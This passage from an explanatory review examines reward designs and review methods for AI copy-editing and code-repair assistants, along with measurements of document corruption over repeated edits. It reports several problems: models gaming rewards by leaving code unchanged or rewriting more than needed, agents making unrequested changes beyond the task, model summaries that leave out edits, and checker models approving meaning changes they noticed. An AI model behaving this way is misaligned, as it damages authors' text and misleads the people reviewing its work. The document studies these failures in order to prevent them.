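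Zhu and colleagues' reward mostly avoids this problem. It penalizes only changes beyond the smallest fix, so the smallest fix scores 0.1 whatever the penalty's weight. Unchanged code scores −0.2, like any other failure, so a failed attempt is penalized no more than making no edit. However, the model still has no reason to attempt a bug that it can fix only with a large rewrite. PRepair's penalty is too small for a failure to score higher than a correct repair, but increasing its weight still reduced performance. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%. The share of minimal repairs also fell, because fewer repairs worked.

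CROCODIL's reward is more likely to favor leaving code unchanged. If unchanged code still compiles, it passes all the tests it passed before and earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for execution, with a similarity of almost 1. A fully correct edit scores less than 0.6 once its size is about twice that of the developer's edit, which takes only 42% more characters and 42% more lines. In the evaluation, the trained model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. Many of those didn't compile because the surrounding code had changed, so leaving a function unchanged often earned no reward. But attempting an edit was also risky, since the original model had passed every test on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The trained model also skipped some small but necessary changes, such as updating a name that had changed elsewhere.

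### Rewards for correcting prose

Sentences in prose often need no edit, so a reward has to distinguish them from the ones that do. The clearest experiments are on Chinese text and use human corrections, rather than tests, to check the model's output.

In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 2.1 for a correction that matches any of the references. A sentence that is still wrong earns 0.1 if the model changed it and −0.05 if it didn't. For a correct sentence, the reward is −0.1 if the model changes it and either 4 or 6 if the model leaves it alone. They tried both values and preferred 6, but GRPO should make the two almost equivalent, because a correct sentence has only two outcomes and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards. The small reward for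 a failed correction does matter, because it encourages the model to attempt a correction when a sentence contains an error.

*CSRP* (Tian, Zhou and Lan, 2026) also rewards efficiency. A perfect correction earns 10 points. A partial correction scores higher when it removes more of the distance to the reference and wastes fewer edits. Leaving a correct sentence alone earns 2 points, and changing it loses points.

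Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VAA-CSEC*, object that Li's reward treats all failed corrections alike, whether they bring the sentence closer to the reference or damage it. They base their own on F0.5, computed from edit distances, and subtract an explicit penalty for overcorrection. Suppose a sentence needs two one-character edits, and the model makes both plus three unnecessary ones. Its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 1, which gives an F0.5 of 0.45. The reward is then:

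- 2 × 0.45 − 0.8 × (5 − 2) / 2 ≈ −0.29

An unchanged sentence would score 0, and fixing only one of the errors would score 1.67. These scores roughly match the preferences of an author who wants a light proofread.

The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning, using one answer per sentence. For Tian and colleagues, the "before" model had supervised training on all the data, including the part that the "after" model used for reinforcement learning.

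| Study | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FCGEC | 58.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 47.0 |
| Li and colleagues | NaCGEC | 47.9 → 62.0 | 41.7 → 47.9 |
| Tian and colleagues | NaCGEC | 52.2 → 57.2 | 36.0 → 35.6 |
| Han and colleagues | CSED-C | 37.3 → 39.2 | 35.8 → 35.5 |
| Han and colleagues | NaSGEC-Exam | 19.9 → 27.7 | 23.0 → 24.2 |

Precision rose in every row while recall stayed about the same or rose, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. For Tian's model, the gain in precision means about 27 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections instead of 33.

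Li's large gain on NaCGEC is less impressive than it looks because the starting model had learned to reason about each sentence before correcting it, which had badly hurt its precision on this test. A model with ordinary supervised training and no reasoning had a precision of 64.0 and a recall of 43.0, so reinforcement learning mainly restored the precision lost to reasoning and helped the model find more errors. An author worried about unnecessary edits might still prefer the model without reasoning.

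NaCGEC is also a weak test of restraint, because about 96% of its sentences contain an error. Han's gains nearly disappear when the model corrects each sentence 32 times and returns the most common answer. On NaSGEC-Exam, this voting raised the F0.5 of the model without reinforcement learning from 20.5 to 41.1, while the best model trained with reinforcement learning reached 41.6. Reinforcement learning could still be worthwhile where 32 attempts per sentence would take too much computation.

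These results may not carry over to English. Li and colleagues avoided the standard English tests because models tend to rewrite sentences for fluency, which those tests penalize. A copy-editing assistant needs to be trained not to rewrite sentences this way.

### What could replace the tests

A human reference can only partly replace a test suite. Any repair that passes the tests gets credit for working, but a good correction that is missing from the reference loses points. Edit distance also ignores meaning, so under all three Chinese rewards, an unnecessary edit that reverses a claim may receive no larger a penalty than a harmless one of the same length.

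Some methods need no human reference corrections. *RLDE* (2026) proposes training an English editor over repeated revisions with a reward that combines several objectives. CEC-Zero, which Han and colleagues summarize, rewards Chinese corrections according to their similarity in meaning and the agreement among the model's own attempts. Rewarding agreement is risky for copy editing because it would reinforce any unnecessary edit that the model makes habitually.

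A developer could replace the tests with a measure of meaning drift, such as two-way entailment, but training would then favor edits that exploit the mistakes of the model judging entailment. The code experiments give reason to expect this, since models trained only to pass tests learned to replace far more code than the bug required.

Planting errors in carefully proofread prose is more promising. The original text is then the smallest correction, and a model that restores it exactly has preserved the meaning. On passages without planted errors, the model would be rewarded for changing nothing. Tian and colleagues did something close to this, taking most of their training sentences from a collection with automatically generated spelling errors. On naturally occurring spelling errors, reinforcement learning raised precision from 58.9 to 66.2 and lowered recall by less than a point. But the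 training data also included about 30,000 sentences from the same source as the test sentences, so this isn't clear evidence that planted errors alone would be enough.

The developer would also have to choose the planted errors carefully. Some errors can be repaired in ways that differ in meaning. For example, "the samples was" could become "the sample was" or "the samples were". Rewarding the model for restoring the original in such cases would teach it to guess, so the highest reward should go to writing a query to the author.

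## Checking edits before the author accepts them

Careful instructions and training do not prevent every unwanted edit, so someone still has to check the edits before they replace the author's text. How hard they are to check depends partly on how they are presented.

| What the assistant returns | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A whole new text | Nothing by itself | Any sentence may have changed, and the author has to find out which |
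| Tracked changes | Hidden edits | The author may approve a bad edit, especially in a long list |
| Replacements for named passages | Changes anywhere else in the text | The replacement may be wrong, or may land in the wrong place |

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 American professionals about what they do when a chat assistant returns a whole new text. Most (86%) said they carried changes into their own draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the whole new version (respondents could give more than one answer). Carrying changes over by hand is safer but slow, because the author has to compare the two versions by eye.

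Tracked changes save the author from searching for each edit. An author who receives a clean copy can still create them by comparing it with the draft in a word processor. The comparison is more reliable than asking the model what it changed, since the model's summary may leave something out.

With passage-level replacement, the model can't alter the rest of the text because it never returns it. InkSync, an editor built by Laban and colleagues, prompts the model for a list of edits. Each edit contains the exact words to replace, the new words, and a flag if the edit adds information. If those exact words don't appear in the draft, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it underlines them, and the author accepts or dismisses the suggestion.

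A replacement can still end up in the wrong place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) describes a test in which a program applied 97 edits with known correct results by search and replace. Eleven went wrong, all because the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the first match. If six clauses of a contract say "within 30 days", for example, an edit meant for the fourth would change the first. A program can avoid this by refusing any edit whose search text isn't unique, which forces the model to quote more of the surrounding sentence.

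The passage named for replacement should also be short. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) reports that accuracy could fall when a model had to regenerate more of the correct code around a bug. An assistant that replaces a whole paragraph to fix one comma can change the paragraph's other sentences, just as it could if it returned a whole new text.

### How carefully people review

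Showing people an edit doesn't ensure that they judge it well. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A model then wrote its own version from each person's rating of the issue, their notes or their full paragraph, and participants had to edit that version until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those changes were slight.

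Some of the paragraphs may have needed no changes. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers more confident and more extreme in the AI versions, and most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a second experiment, a pop-up told writers about such distortions before they edited, but they edited no more often.

Doctors reviewing text in their own field also missed errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and the physicians sent 35 to 45% of these faulty drafts unedited.

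Smooth prose may be part of the reason, since a bad copy edit usually reads well. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of textual properties such as readability.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. But misheard words are probably easier to spot than a plausible change of meaning. The paper also notes that omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to recognize what is absent. This is a strong argument for tracked changes, which show a deleted "perhaps" with a line through it instead of removing it without a trace.

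InkSync's second experiment tested ways to help people catch inaccurate edits among those shown to them. Participants customized emails with GPT-4, which the researchers had set up to suggest some inaccurate edits. Without help, participants accepted an average of 2.3 out of 3.0 inaccurate edits, even though they had to approve each one separately. They accepted 1.7 out of 3.1 when the program marked edits that added information and proposed web searches to verify them. With both this help and a later audit of the AI-written passages, someone dismissed or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits, compared with 23% with neither.

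These warnings probably worked better than the pop-up about political opinions because they pointed to a particular edit and offered a way to check it. But they would be less useful for copy editing, because the model selects which edits to flag, and changing "may" to "will" might not count as adding information.

### Damage over many edits

If an author accepts a bad edit, it carries over into the next round. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when nobody checks between rounds. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction.

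Every task in the test comes with a second task that reverses it, so the test doesn't need human-corrected versions. In one task, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. Each test runs ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits.

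A separate program for each domain then compares the result with the original. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not.

After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models scored 80.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5 (GPT-5.4) out of 100, so they had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly corrupted it, which a word count would not detect.

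The table shows how the conditions affected GPT-5.4. The standard test includes distractors, which are files on a related subject that the model didn't need for the task.

| Condition | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| No distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

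Removing the distractors made almost no difference at first, but a difference of more than six points by the end. Document size mattered even more, which is a good reason to give an assistant one chapter at a time.

All four models tested with tools did worse than without them, by about six points on average. This is surprising, since a model that can run code could change one line and leave the rest of a file alone. But the models often edited by writing out files instead. GPT-5.4 did so in about half of its tasks, and GPT-4.1 in three-quarters. The experiment didn't test *restricting* a model to named passages, which is different from giving it tools. In a May 2026 follow-up, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Laban and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple setup does not represent commercial products, which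 can add verification steps.

Most of the tasks behind the 25% figure reorganize or convert a document, which is much harder than correcting its commas, so the figure is not an estimate of the damage from proofreading. The test also excludes requests to improve the style, because no instruction could reliably reverse those edits.

### How errors compound

Even a small risk per round adds up. Suppose each round of editing has a 2% chance of changing a claim without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one such change is:

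- After 10 rounds: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- After 20 rounds: 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for DELEGATE-52. If every round trip preserved the same share of the content, the score after ten round trips would be the score after one, as a fraction, raised to the tenth power.

| Model | After 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
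| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

The prediction is too pessimistic for all five models because the damage is uneven. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many others lost almost nothing. After 20 edits, 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs still hadn't had a loss that large. Some documents are probably much harder than others, and later edits can't ruin content that is already ruined.

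A few clean rounds of edits give an author weak evidence that the next round will be clean. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

### Newer systems

Models are improving quickly on this test. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months later. The published scores don't cover models newer than GPT-5.4, so the best evidence on those comes from a different test.

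*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three office assistants on 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, slides and documents. Each task specified what had to change and what had to stay the same. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labeled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because it also made a hidden worksheet visible.

None of the three assistants fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across three files. The checking program found changes to document text outside the target in all 49 sets of files that Codex delivered. However, no people reviewed the program's verdicts, and it may have rejected harmless differences. *DocOps* (2026) similarly describes agents that make the requested edit but damage headings, bookmarks or formulas elsewhere in the file.

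Restricting edits to a passage doesn't prevent unwanted changes within it. In one of Wu and Wu's cases, WorkBuddy, another of the assistants, correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the requirements. The user had authorized a change to that term, so a tool that protected everything else would have allowed the omission.

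### When another model does the checking

Since people miss so much, developers may want a second model to review the edits. This doesn't work well if the model only judges whether two versions mean the same thing. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well documents had been preserved. Among documents that had stayed about the same length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the actual scores.

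Kaliutau ran a more precise test in November 2026. He took 80 short passages and changed how strongly each one stated a claim, for example from "roughly" to "exactly", "some" to "all" or "may" to "will". The bare version of each passage made only that change. In a second version, a model also reworded the surrounding sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word.

Four fairly small models judged whether the versions meant the same as the original. They should have rejected every one. In a third condition, they judged the rewritten versions again with a checklist that covered every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and whether something was possible or necessary. They were instructed to reject any text that changed one of these, even if the gist matched. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the altered passage.

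| Checker | Change alone | Change inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Some of the checkers noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, calling the shift "minor". It then rejected the same rewrite when it had the checklist.

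In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 seemed to contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. This makes the higher approval rates more worrying, since the checkers had more reasons to reject those texts. But it makes the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a checker could have rejected a rewrite for one of the other changes and still missed the planted one.

The audit also didn't include full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so a checker that rejected every rewrite would have looked perfect. GLM's results hint at excessive strictness. When harmless versions, which differed only in the heading, appeared beside the rewrites, GLM accepted 95% of them without the checklist and 90% with it. Some extra strictness is tolerable for a copy edit, since the author loses little time by overruling the checker.

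These results suggest that it is better to show a checker each edit separately, beside the original wording, than to ask it to judge a whole new text. Adding the checklist might work better still, but the audit didn't test the two together.

### A checking order

The following order suits an author who has asked for a copy edit. Some steps have stronger evidence than others, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

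1. **Protect quotations, numbers, names and hedges.** List them before editing starts, and confirm afterward that each one still appears in the same place and applies to the same claim. In the school attendance report, the list would include "may", "could be" and "four of the six schools". *Partly tested:* Kaliutau's checklist helped model checkers reject texts with altered hedges and quantities, but the audit did not test quotations or names.

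2. **List every edit.** Have software compare the two versions, and read the old and new wording side by side. If two edits fall in the same clause, read them together. *Partly tested:* model checkers approved fewer bad edits when each stood alone, but InkSync's users still accepted most inaccurate edits from a list.

3. **Separate corrections from optional suggestions.** Reject every edit that fixes no error unless the author actively wants it, so that an edit the author overlooks leaves the original wording in place. *Untested* as a step for authors, although majority voting can do some of the sorting automatically.

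4. **Query what is ambiguous.** If a correction depends on a guess about the meaning, restore the original and write an author query. *Untested* with AI assistants, though it is standard practice among human editors.

5. **Compare the final text with the first original, not the last version.** Keep an untouched copy of the draft for this purpose, because comparing successive versions misses changes from earlier rounds. *Untested as a remedy:* DELEGATE-52 shows that damage accumulates over repeated edits, but not how much of it an author would catch this way.
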